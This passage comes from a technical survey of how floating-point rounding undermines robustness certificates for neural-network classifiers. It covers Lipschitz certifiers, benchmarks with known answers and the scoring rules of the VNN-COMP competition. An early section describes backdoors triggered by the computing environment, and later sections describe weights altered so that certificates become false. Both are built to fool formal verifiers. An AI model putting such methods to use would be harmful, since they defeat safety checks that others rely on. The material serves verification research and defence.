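Szász and colleagues removed that restriction by building backdoors triggered by the computing environment instead of the input. In a handwritten-digit classifier, an active backdoor reduced test accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. In one case, the same network, on the same graphics processor and with the same library, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

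They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (in three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images, since certifying any image would mean missing the backdoor.

| What activates the backdoor | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
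| A number format other than the verifier's | 0 of 10 |
| Summation order, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Summation order, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| Summation order, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the third test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because these tools may compute wider intervals or add in a different order. They also tested the older backdoor of Zombori and colleagues and got results for eight configurations, of which MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly failed and the other five passed. All three that failed rely on some form of optimisation, which is consistent with the backdoor attacking the verifier's own arithmetic.

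These results show what an attacker who supplies the network can do, but not how often rounding invalidates a certificate for an ordinary network. The backdoor in the last row also stayed inactive in all eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it, although nothing guarantees that it would elsewhere.

A verifier can account for any order of summation by allowing for the largest rounding error that any order could produce. When a program adds three numbers, the total rounding error is at most about 2u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the unit roundoff. For 1, 1 and 16,777,216 in single precision, this bound is just over 2, which covers the error when the program returns 16,777,216 instead of 16,777,218. However, the bound grows with the number of terms and their size, even when the actual error does not.

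### Lipschitz certification and the verifier's own arithmetic

Both kinds of rounding are easy to separate in Lipschitz certification, a method that needs very little computation per input. It measures the distance between inputs as a straight line. For each pair of classes, it uses a Lipschitz constant L, which means that a change of length t in the input alters the difference between the two scores by at most L × t. If the correct class leads by m, the input is robust against that competitor whenever

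m > L × ε.

For example, if the correct class leads by 1.2, with L = 3 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the correct class stays ahead.

The certifier computes the constant L from the network's weights, once per network for each pair of classes. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two points further apart. L is therefore the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the last layer's rows for the two classes.

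If the computed spectral norm is too small, the certifier can issue a false certificate. The usual algorithm, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so its estimate tends to be too small. Gram iteration approaches it from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never below the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring with square roots. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the true norm is 2. The bound is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one round and 2.001 after two.

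Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier on Gram iteration and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. The certifier computes with exact fractions. To keep them short, it cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places in each iteration and increases the norm by a bound on the resulting error.

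An earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had several errors, one of which comes from underflow. In one example, a network has two weights of about ±1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that single precision stores with full accuracy. The square of such a weight is around 10⁻⁷⁶, which single precision rounds to zero. The earlier certifier therefore computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every output at every radius, even for an input exactly on the decision boundary. The correct constant is about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. A newer certifier returns 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far too high but safe. The result is too high because the square-root routine starts at 1, works downwards and stops once a step changes the result by no more than a tolerance of 10⁻¹¹.

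Another error came from a constant of 10⁻⁹ that the earlier program added to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This distorts the result when the length is only 10⁻¹⁰. For a layer with the single weight 10⁻⁵, the program estimated a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low. The effect was much larger on a digit classifier with very small weights in one layer. The program certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

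Safe arithmetic made almost no difference to the number of certificates on normally trained networks. The new certifier certified 95.74% of the images in the MNIST digit test set, compared with 95.76% for the earlier one. The gap was 0.05 percentage points on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 0.30 points on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Safe arithmetic did need more computing time. Computing the norms took about 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network.

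### Counterexamples to exact certificates

Tobler and colleagues left the network's own rounding for future work. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the same three networks and showed that this rounding can invalidate a certificate, even though a Lipschitz certifier usually overestimates how far the margin can fall. For each network and number format, Murray collected 30 counterexamples. Each pairs an input that the exact certifier certifies with a second input, within the radius of the first, that the running network puts in a different class.

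| Format | Unit roundoff | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The counterexamples' radii shrink with the roundoff, but no format eliminates the counterexamples. These radii are also far below the radii people normally certify for these networks, which are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. At those larger radii, Murray searched for ordinary images that would refute a certificate in single precision and found none.

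The result changes when an attacker chooses the weights. Murray altered the networks so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. A certifier that analyzes only the exact function cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals. The altered MNIST network kept a test accuracy of 98.33%, and the exact certifier certified 9,549 of its test images at radius 0.3. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, as well as 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher because the search does not find every counterexample.

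### A condition that includes the network's rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for the difference between the exact and the computed margin. For every competing class, the condition is

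m̂ − L × ε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0.

Here m̂ is the margin the network computes at the original input, E₀ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at every point of the region. Subtracting E₀ from m̂ gives a lower bound on the exact margin at the original input. Subtracting L × ε as well gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any other point in the region, and then subtracting E₁ gives a lower bound on the computed margin there. With a margin of 1.2 and L × ε = 0.9, the input passes if E₀ + E₁ = 0.05 but fails if E₀ + E₁ = 0.35, even though it passes the exact check in both cases.

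To find the allowances, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. Let Dₖ be the largest possible distance between the exact and the computed output of layer k. The input has no error, so D₀ = 0, and after that

Dₖ = αₖ × Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ.

The factor αₖ is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm and covers the growth of earlier errors. The term βₖ covers new errors, and apart from small contributions from biases and underflow it is the product of three numbers:

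- the largest possible length of the layer's input
- the spectral norm of the weight matrix with all its entries made positive
- κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron

For 512 inputs per neuron, κ is about 0.00003 in single precision and 0.28 in half precision, so a single half-precision layer could add an error of more than a quarter of the scale of its values. These formulas hold for any order of summation as long as nothing overflows, which the certifier checks for the whole region at each layer. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

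The certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It computes the spectral norms in double precision and tracks the rounding error, which cuts the computation time for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The bounds still agree with the exact ones to about ten digits.

### Certificates lost to the allowance

Allowing for the network's rounding affects certification. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes.

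| Test set | Exact network only | With the rounding allowance | With a measured allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Five of the six networks lose between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points, and the CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.2 points, so network size does not explain the difference. Murray traces it to the length of the input compared with the radius. The allowance grows with the length of the input, while the term L × ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images are on average about 207 times as long as the radius, and EMNIST images only 35 times. The average allowance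 is therefore slightly larger than the average L × ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it on EMNIST. Network width has a smaller effect. When Murray widened the layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points.

Most of the 2,722 CIFAR-10 certificates that the allowance removed were probably correct. Murray's search at the same radius had refuted none of them. The worst-case formula assumes that errors in every layer combine in the most harmful way, which rarely happens in practice. An input loses a valid certificate when its spare margin is larger than the actual rounding error but smaller than the bound on that error. A more accurate bound can recover such certificates without admitting false ones.

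The last column of the table shows one way to get a more accurate bound. Before deployment, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and measures how far the single-precision values deviate at the original input. It then measures the size of the values in each layer and adds a limit on how much they can change within the region. Both measurements replace worst-case estimates, and the result is still a proof. On CIFAR-10, this recovered about half of the lost certificates.

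The trade-off is most severe for the altered networks. Murray's certifier issues no certificates for them at the usual radii, so on MNIST it withholds all 9,549 to exclude the 24 known to be false. This is right when rounding errors could be this large, but it leaves the user unable to tell which of the other images are robust.

The way a verifier accounts for rounding also affects how much of its certification result it loses. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that adds a rounding term for each multiplication, and these terms build up through the network. As shipped, GPUPoly's single-precision mode could certify almost no correctly classified images on four of the five image sets, so Murray used a more generous version that undercounts some of the rounding. Even this version kept only 7% of its exact-arithmetic result on CIFAR-10 and 35% on Fashion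 MNIST, compared with 77% and 99% for Murray's certifier with measurements. On MNIST, both kept more than 99%. The two tools certify differently shaped regions, so their absolute scores are not directly comparable, but these percentages measure each tool against its own exact-arithmetic result.

The number format can matter more than any of these refinements. Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, and neither certified anything in half precision. If speed and memory allow, running the deployed network in double precision may be the simplest way to keep borderline certificates. Running only the verifier in double precision reduces the verifier's errors but not the network's.

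### Verifying the program code

A verifier can avoid allowances for rounding error by analysing the program that runs the network, including every rounding step as the hardware would perform it. General-purpose software verifiers can do this for C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answer for each program was known in advance, for example from how it was built or from trying every input.

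On average, each tool gave a correct answer for roughly 100 programs (11%), a wrong answer for 27 (3%) and no conclusive answer for 785 (86%). About one in five definite answers was wrong, so precise reasoning about rounding did not make these tools reliable. They also could not dependably handle more than one layer at a time. Some lacked full support for the standard mathematical functions, but supplying explicit code for those functions helped only slightly. For now, this approach avoids losing certificates to an allowance for rounding error, but it loses many more because the analysis is too difficult.

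### A false certificate without rounding error

A certificate can contradict a known adversarial example for reasons other than rounding. In November 2026, *FocusBranch* reported that auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation tool, had returned "verified" on some few-pixel attack problems for which other programs had found adversarial examples. The paper gives no count, and it attributes the errors to the implementation, since the underlying method is sound. For this type of attack, the code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, regardless of the limits the user sets, but some of the tested networks take rescaled inputs that can fall outside that range.

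If the verifier and the network use different input ranges, the verifier can leave out part of the region it is supposed to cover. For example, if a rescaled pixel can range from −2 to 2, bounds computed for values between 0 and 1 don't cover the rest, and neither double precision nor a wider rounding allowance would reliably make up for the missing inputs. Anyone investigating a contradictory result should therefore check that the input ranges match before changing a tolerance.

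## Tests on problems whose answer is known

To count missed certificates, a tester has to know which inputs are robust. Most benchmarks use trained networks and real data, and nobody knows the true answer for the hard cases. If every verifier times out on an image, the image may be robust, or it may have an adversarial example that no search has found. Ladner and colleagues write that even in the annual competition, the true answer is "generally not known a priori".

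Comparing verifiers helps only if at least one of them is right. In the 2023 competition, Marabou certified every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and no participant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Anyone who had assumed those results were correct would have faulted the other verifiers for each instance they failed to certify.

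ReluSplitter, the tool behind *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, makes existing problems harder by rewriting the network so that more neurons have an undecided phase, while the function stays the same. The new problem has the same answer as the original, so it has a known answer only if the original did.

### Instances built to be robust

VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues released in May 2026, builds each network and input together in a way that guarantees robustness. They ran five verifiers on 225 instances of nine kinds, using a 32-core processor and a limit of 600 seconds per instance, or 360 seconds for polynomial networks. The right answer is always UNSAT, so every SAT answer is a false counterexample, and every "unknown" or timeout is a missed certificate.

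One construction starts from the exact robustness radius, r*. For a ReLU network with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest input change that brings each competing class's score level with the correct class's. The smallest of these four changes gives r*. Troxell and colleagues then set ε to a fraction of r*, from 0.5 to 0.9999. If r* is 0.1 and the minimum margin falls steadily by 5 per unit of radius, the margin is 0.25 at a fraction of 0.5, 0.0005 at 0.999 and 0.00005 at 0.9999.

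Another construction fixes the margin directly and needs no solver. With a single input x and x₀ = 0, it uses two neurons that receive

z₁ = x + γ and z₂ = −x + γ.

The correct class's score is the larger of the two outputs, and every other score is 0. Since z₁ and z₂ add up to 2γ, the larger one is at least γ, and it equals γ at x = 0, so the minimum margin is exactly γ. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, both neurons receive values between −0.09 and 0.11. A verifier that bounds them separately cannot rule out that both outputs are zero, so it cannot prove a positive margin without splitting or a tighter relaxation. The full version has 100 inputs and up to 128 such pairs, takes the lowest score over all pairs, and uses values of γ from 10⁻⁵ to 100.

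### What the verifiers answered

The table shows how many instances each verifier certified. A dash means that it did not support the networks.

| Why the instance is robust | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε is below the computed exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| One neuron of each pair is always active | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
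| The margin is smallest at a corner of the box | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired ReLUs have a difference that is never negative | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| The first layers map the whole region to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Every layer shrinks the perturbation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One term dominates a linear attention layer | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| The ranking in a softmax attention layer cannot change | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
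| A polynomial boundary passes just outside the region | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

Marabou gave five of the eight false SAT answers, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none. Some of the eight were at 0.999 times the exact radius. Marabou's five were about 4% of its definite answers. The five verifiers also timed out or returned "unknown" 166 times in total, so counting only wrong answers would leave out most of the missed certificates.

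α,β-CROWN certified the most instances overall, 193, but on the exact-radius instances it certified fewer than NeuralSAT and nnenum. Troxell and colleagues' tables combine all the fractions, so they do not show how quickly each verifier's success rate falls as ε approaches r*.

PyRAT averaged 98.9 seconds on the 31 exact-radius instances, with each timeout counted as 600 seconds. At most five instances can therefore have timed out, so at least seven of the 12 that PyRAT failed to certify must have ended early. More time would not have helped with those seven or more. The early stops may reflect a numerical limit near the boundary, but a memory limit or a program error could have the same effect. On the corner and paired-ReLU instances, PyRAT's average times are consistent with every failure running to the time limit.

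A small margin alone did not cause every verifier to fail. PyRAT certified all 14 instances with paired neurons, including those with a minimum margin of 10⁻⁵. All five verifiers certified all 50 networks with shrinking perturbations, where the guaranteed margin is as low as 0.0001. The actual margin may be larger because the guarantee is conservative.

### Moving the region towards a curved boundary

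The polynomial networks use powers in place of ReLUs and have two classes. To build an instance, Troxell and colleagues follow a random line until the two scores are equal, which gives them a point on the decision boundary. They place x₀ at a distance of 0.02 from that point and set ε = 0.02 − δ, so the known boundary point lies outside the region by the buffer δ.

α,β-CROWN ran on five instances per setting, with a time limit of 300 seconds. The standard setting had 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, tenth powers and a buffer of 0.005.

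| Change from the standard setting | Certified | Mean time when certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s |
| Buffer 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 6.6 s |
| Buffer 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 7.9 s |
| Power 16 | 5 of 5 | 8.0 s |
| Power 18 | 4 of 5 | 8.5 s |
| Power 20 | 3 of 5 | 9.5 s |
| Power 22 | 2 of 5 | 8.9 s |

Varying the number of inputs between 50 and 300, or the number of hidden neurons between 50 and 500, caused no timeouts. Reducing the buffer caused timeouts, but so did raising the power with the buffer fixed at 0.005. A timeout near the boundary is therefore weak evidence of a tolerance problem.

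In a separate comparison with one instance per buffer, α,β-CROWN took 32 to 35 seconds at every buffer from 0.002 down to 0.0002, then timed out at 0.0001. NeuralSAT timed out at all of these buffers. The abrupt change in α,β-CROWN's result could come from a numerical threshold, or from a proof method that narrowly fails and leaves the verifier with a much slower one. One instance per buffer is not enough to tell which.

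### Difficulty or tolerance

Small margins require more splits even in exact arithmetic. VeriStress-GT changes the instance but keeps the verifier's settings fixed, so its timeouts reflect both this difficulty and any effect of tolerances. The false SAT answers are better evidence of numerical error, since difficulty alone cannot produce them. But a programming error can also produce them, and Troxell and colleagues did not rerun the verifiers at other settings to distinguish the two causes.

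They also compute a difficulty profile for each instance, which includes the smallest margin found by sampling and a measure of how loose interval bounds are. The looseness measure is roughly

(sampled minimum margin − interval lower bound) / sampled minimum margin.

If the interval bound is −1, this measure is 2 for a margin of 1 and about 10,000 for a margin of 0.0001. A high value can therefore result from loose bounds or just a small margin, so it can't be used to tell which of them caused a timeout.

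Separating the effects of difficulty and tolerance requires running the same instance at several tolerances. VeriStress-GT, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, all benchmarks with known answers, do not include such an experiment. In the closest test, Zhou and colleagues deliberately corrupted a verifier's bounds by varying amounts, but that test concerns false certificates.

### Labels that depend on tolerances

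The "exact" radius comes from a solver that has its own tolerances, but some of the resulting errors are harmless. If the solver accepts a point where the competing class's score is still 10⁻⁶ too low to change the prediction, the reported radius is slightly too small, and an instance with ε below that radius is still robust.

The optimality gap, by contrast, can make the reported radius too large. Suppose the true radius is 0.001 and the solver stops at 0.001001, within an absolute gap of 10⁻⁶. If ε is set to 0.9999 times the reported radius, it is about 0.0010009, which exceeds the true radius. The instance is then labeled robust when it is not, and a verifier that correctly answers SAT appears to have made an error. A relative gap of 10⁻⁴ guarantees only that the true radius is at least 0.9999 times the reported one, which leaves no margin at that fraction.

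Troxell and colleagues do not give their solver's gap. It would be safer to multiply the fraction by the solver's proven lower bound than by the best radius found. Replaying the eight SAT answers in high precision would also show whether any of them exposes a wrong label, but they do not report doing this.

The polynomial labels are less certain. A proof of robustness would have to show that no part of the decision boundary enters the region. Troxell and colleagues instead search for a point in the region where the margin μ is zero, by minimising μ² from 50 random starting points. They discard the instance if the smallest value is below 10⁻⁶ and otherwise label it robust. This has three consequences:

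- **The search can miss a counterexample.** A local search may overlook a small area where the margin is negative. When α,β-CROWN certifies an instance, its proof supports the label. For the four timeouts at a buffer of 0.0001, the label rests on the search alone.
- **The cut-off removes borderline instances.** Because the search squares the margin, a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a margin of 0.001. A robust instance with a minimum margin of 0.0005 gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the procedure discards it if the search finds that minimum. The surviving margins are probably at least 1,000 times Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance.
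- **The buffer affects which networks remain.** At a buffer of 0.0001, a margin of 0.001 is possible only if the margin rises by about 10 or more per unit of distance. Smaller buffers therefore favour networks with steeper margins.

Homotopy continuation could in principle replace the search, but for the standard setting it would have to follow more than 10⁹⁵ paths.

Even an analytic margin can disappear through rounding when the network is stored. In the construction with paired neurons, the two biases are γ − w·x₀ and γ + w·x₀, where w is the pair's list of weights. If γ is 10⁻⁵ and w·x₀ is 1,000, single precision rounds the biases to −1,000 and 1,000. Both neurons then receive 0 at x₀, so the margin is 0 instead of 10⁻⁵. PyRAT's 14 certificates suggest that this did not happen in the published instances, but it is worth checking the stored parameters of any new instances.

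For very small problems, a tester can avoid these difficulties by trying every possible input value. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* does this for 16 networks with a single input, each trained to approximate a polynomial. The benchmark finds each network's largest error over a short interval. The verifier must then decide whether the error stays below each of six thresholds, three below the true maximum and three above. The correct answers are found without a solver and account for the program's own rounding. But each threshold is twice the previous one, so the gap between a threshold and the true maximum is rarely as small as a solver tolerance. Trying every value is also impractical for images, because even two inputs give more than 10¹⁸ combinations.

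### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers issue false certificates. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the perturbation region and to classify the rest of the region correctly. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find. This left 206 instances with hidden counterexamples, for which any UNSAT answer is wrong.

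They tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds, using two versions of Marabou and two ways of splitting for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

| Verifier | False certificates |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
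| PyRAT | 0 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, which both tools use to compute bounds. Its code for average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean, treated every window as moving by its own width. The test networks used a different step size, so the computed bounds were invalid. The developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unknown.

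A test with corrupted bounds suggests that the benchmark would miss small numerical errors, even though the hidden counterexamples in two of the networks lie on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the decision boundary. Zhou and colleagues shrank the input region and the neuron bounds inside α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by an adjustable factor. On four networks, they had to shrink them by 26% to 50% before either verifier falsely certified an instance.

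The planted points lie in the outermost 2% of the region, so shrinking the region by just over 2% excludes them. The verifiers still failed to certify the smaller region, probably because their bounds were too loose to complete a proof within 100 seconds. A numerical error of 10⁻⁶ could go unnoticed for the same reason, since this kind of benchmark exposes an unsound verifier only if the verifier finishes its flawed proof.

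SoundnessBench also contains 260 instances without a planted counterexample. Attacks found no counterexamples for these instances, but some may still exist, so a verifier that fails to certify one may or may not have missed a robust instance.

### Boolean formulas with known answers

SAT ReLU tests for both errors. It turns Boolean formulas into networks, and its competition version has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes a similar set of 96 and explains how the answers are known in advance. To make a formula with a solution, the program first picks the solution and then generates random clauses that agree with it. To make one without a solution, it starts from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replaces a clause C with two clauses, "C or x" and "C or not x". Together these are equivalent to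 C, so the formula still has no solution.

Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network has two outputs:

- y₁ is 1 minus a penalty for each violated clause. The penalty is ReLU(1 − s), where s adds up x for every variable x in the clause and 1 − x for every "not x".
- y₂ adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. Each term is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The second condition forces each coordinate of the input to be 0 or 1, and the first then requires the input to satisfy every clause. The labels depend on this construction being correct. An earlier published condition meant to force coordinates to 0 or 1 also held for every value in between, and the 2025 benchmark corrects it.

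Tolerances affect the two halves of the benchmark very differently. Suppose a verifier accepts y₁ ≥ 1 − τ and y₂ ≤ τ. If a formula has no solution, rounding every input to 0 or 1 must violate some clause. The inputs differ from their rounded values by at most τ in total, so that clause still has a penalty of at least 1 − τ, and y₁ is at most τ. No input meets both relaxed conditions unless τ is at least 0.5. If a verifier fails to certify one of these instances, the cause is therefore almost certainly the difficulty of the search.

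A formula with a solution has no slack, because y₁ can never exceed 1 and y₂ can never fall below 0. If a verifier requires y₁ ≥ 1.000001 to guard against rounding, it finds no counterexample and may issue a false certificate. SAT ReLU is thus a sensitive test for constraints that are too strict, but it provides little information about robust inputs with small margins.

### An error that no tolerance would cure

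Troxell and colleagues also used the exact-radius construction to make instances that are not robust, by setting ε above r*. These instances exposed a bug in an open-source verifier that their paper does not name. The verifier's routine for running a mixed-integer solver before the main search checked the competing classes one after another but returned only the last result.

Suppose the correct class has three competitors, and only the first can overtake it within the region. The right answer is SAT, but the routine returned UNSAT. It would have done so even if the first competitor won by 10 points, or if each part had been solved in exact arithmetic. After the correction, the routine returns SAT as soon as it finds a competitor that can win, UNSAT only if none can, and "unknown" if it finds no winner but leaves some competitor undecided.

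The 225 robust instances could not have revealed this bug, since UNSAT is the right answer to all of them. A verifier that always answered UNSAT would get a perfect score on that set, so a test for missed certificates also needs instances that are not robust.

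## How the verification competition judges borderline answers

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of about equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final instances. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks.

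### When a guess pays

A correct SAT or UNSAT answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown", a timeout or a crash earns 0. If a tool's answer is wrong with probability p, it earns on average

10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p,

so a guess pays only if p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. The limit used to be 1/11, because the penalty was only 100 points in the edition described by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

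Suppose a verifier computes a lower bound of −10⁻⁷ on the margin, and its developer knows that 95% of inputs with such a bound are robust. The verifier has no proof, but answering UNSAT would earn 9.5 − 7.5 = 2 points on average. If only 90% were robust, the same answer would lose 6 points on average, so "unknown" would be better. The scoring discourages careless claims, but a verifier can still raise its expected score by answering without a proof.

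The incentive to answer UNSAT is stronger than this because the organisers usually don't know the true answer. When tools disagree, the rules count a SAT answer as right if and only if the tool that gave it submits a valid counterexample. A false UNSAT therefore loses points only if some other tool finds a counterexample. If the chance of that is q, the average score becomes 10 − 160pq. When the minimum margin is barely negative, the violating inputs may fill only a tiny part of the region, so q can be small. At q = 1/4, a tool could be wrong a quarter of the time and still break even.

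To compare benchmarks of different sizes, the organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. In 2026, two tools fell on either side of the break-even point on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 instances from sentence classifiers. nnenum gave 841 correct and 54 wrong answers, an error rate of 6.0%, and finished with 310 points. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 wrong answers, an error rate of 8.2%, and finished with −3,270 points. Negative totals count as zero, so NeuralSAT scored 0 on the benchmark, and further errors there would not have lowered its score. If it had answered "unknown" on the 86 instances it got wrong, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third overall instead of fourth.

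In 2022, the fastest tool on an instance got two extra points and the second fastest got one, so a tool that reran a doubtful case with tighter tolerances could lose this bonus even if the rerun succeeded. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the organisers dropped the bonus. A tool can now use its full time limit, though on safeNLP the limit is only 20 seconds per instance.

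### Counterexamples before 2025

The 2022 competition required counterexample files. α,β-CROWN received a penalty for a correct SAT answer because its competition version had not saved the counterexample. The files also exposed false certificates. CGDTest, which searches for violations by gradient descent, gave 41 incorrect results, often answering UNSAT where other tools had found counterexamples.

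In 2024, the files were supposed to contain the input and the network's outputs. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from those the organisers computed with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. The rules did not clearly cover this case, so the organisers ignored the submitted outputs and used their own. Tools also received penalties that year for correct answers in the wrong format, so a high penalty count does not necessarily indicate a numerical problem. NeuralSAT, for example, received 281 penalties and an overall score of 0 before the organisers published updated results.

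Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the fixed tolerance that earlier editions allowed on the constraints, and the rules in the 2022 and 2024 reports do not mention such a tolerance.

### Two sets of results in 2025

In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not found this problem in previous competitions. They scored the results both without a tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and used the scores without a tolerance for the official ranking. The table shows the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

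| Tool | Score, tolerance 0 | Score, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Credited UNSAT answers, 0 | Credited UNSAT answers, 10⁻⁶ | Penalties, 0 | Penalties, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
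| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

Wu (2025) points out in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the participants, that the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place. But it also turned 433 credited UNSAT answers into penalties, a difference of 160 points per answer. α,β-CROWN's answers stayed the same, but its score rose because some of its rivals lost points.

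The number of credited SAT answers did not change for any tool. This suggests that near-miss counterexamples earned points in both versions, and that the tolerance only determined whether they counted against UNSAT answers. If so, the version without a tolerance gave points to contradictory SAT and UNSAT answers on the same instance.

SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433 changes. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and returns UNSAT if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so many of the 382 were probably false certificates. The other 51 came from NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT. Some of these may also have been false certificates, and others may have been correct proofs overruled because of a near miss. The published totals do not separate the two.

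A near miss can come from an instance that also has large violations. A search that stops at the first violation may return an input with a margin of −10⁻⁹ even if the margin falls to −3 elsewhere in the region, and another machine may compute +10⁻⁹ for the same input. A tool can avoid this by searching until it finds a larger violation. Kaulen and colleagues hope the problem will motivate research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

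### How a tolerance changes the problem

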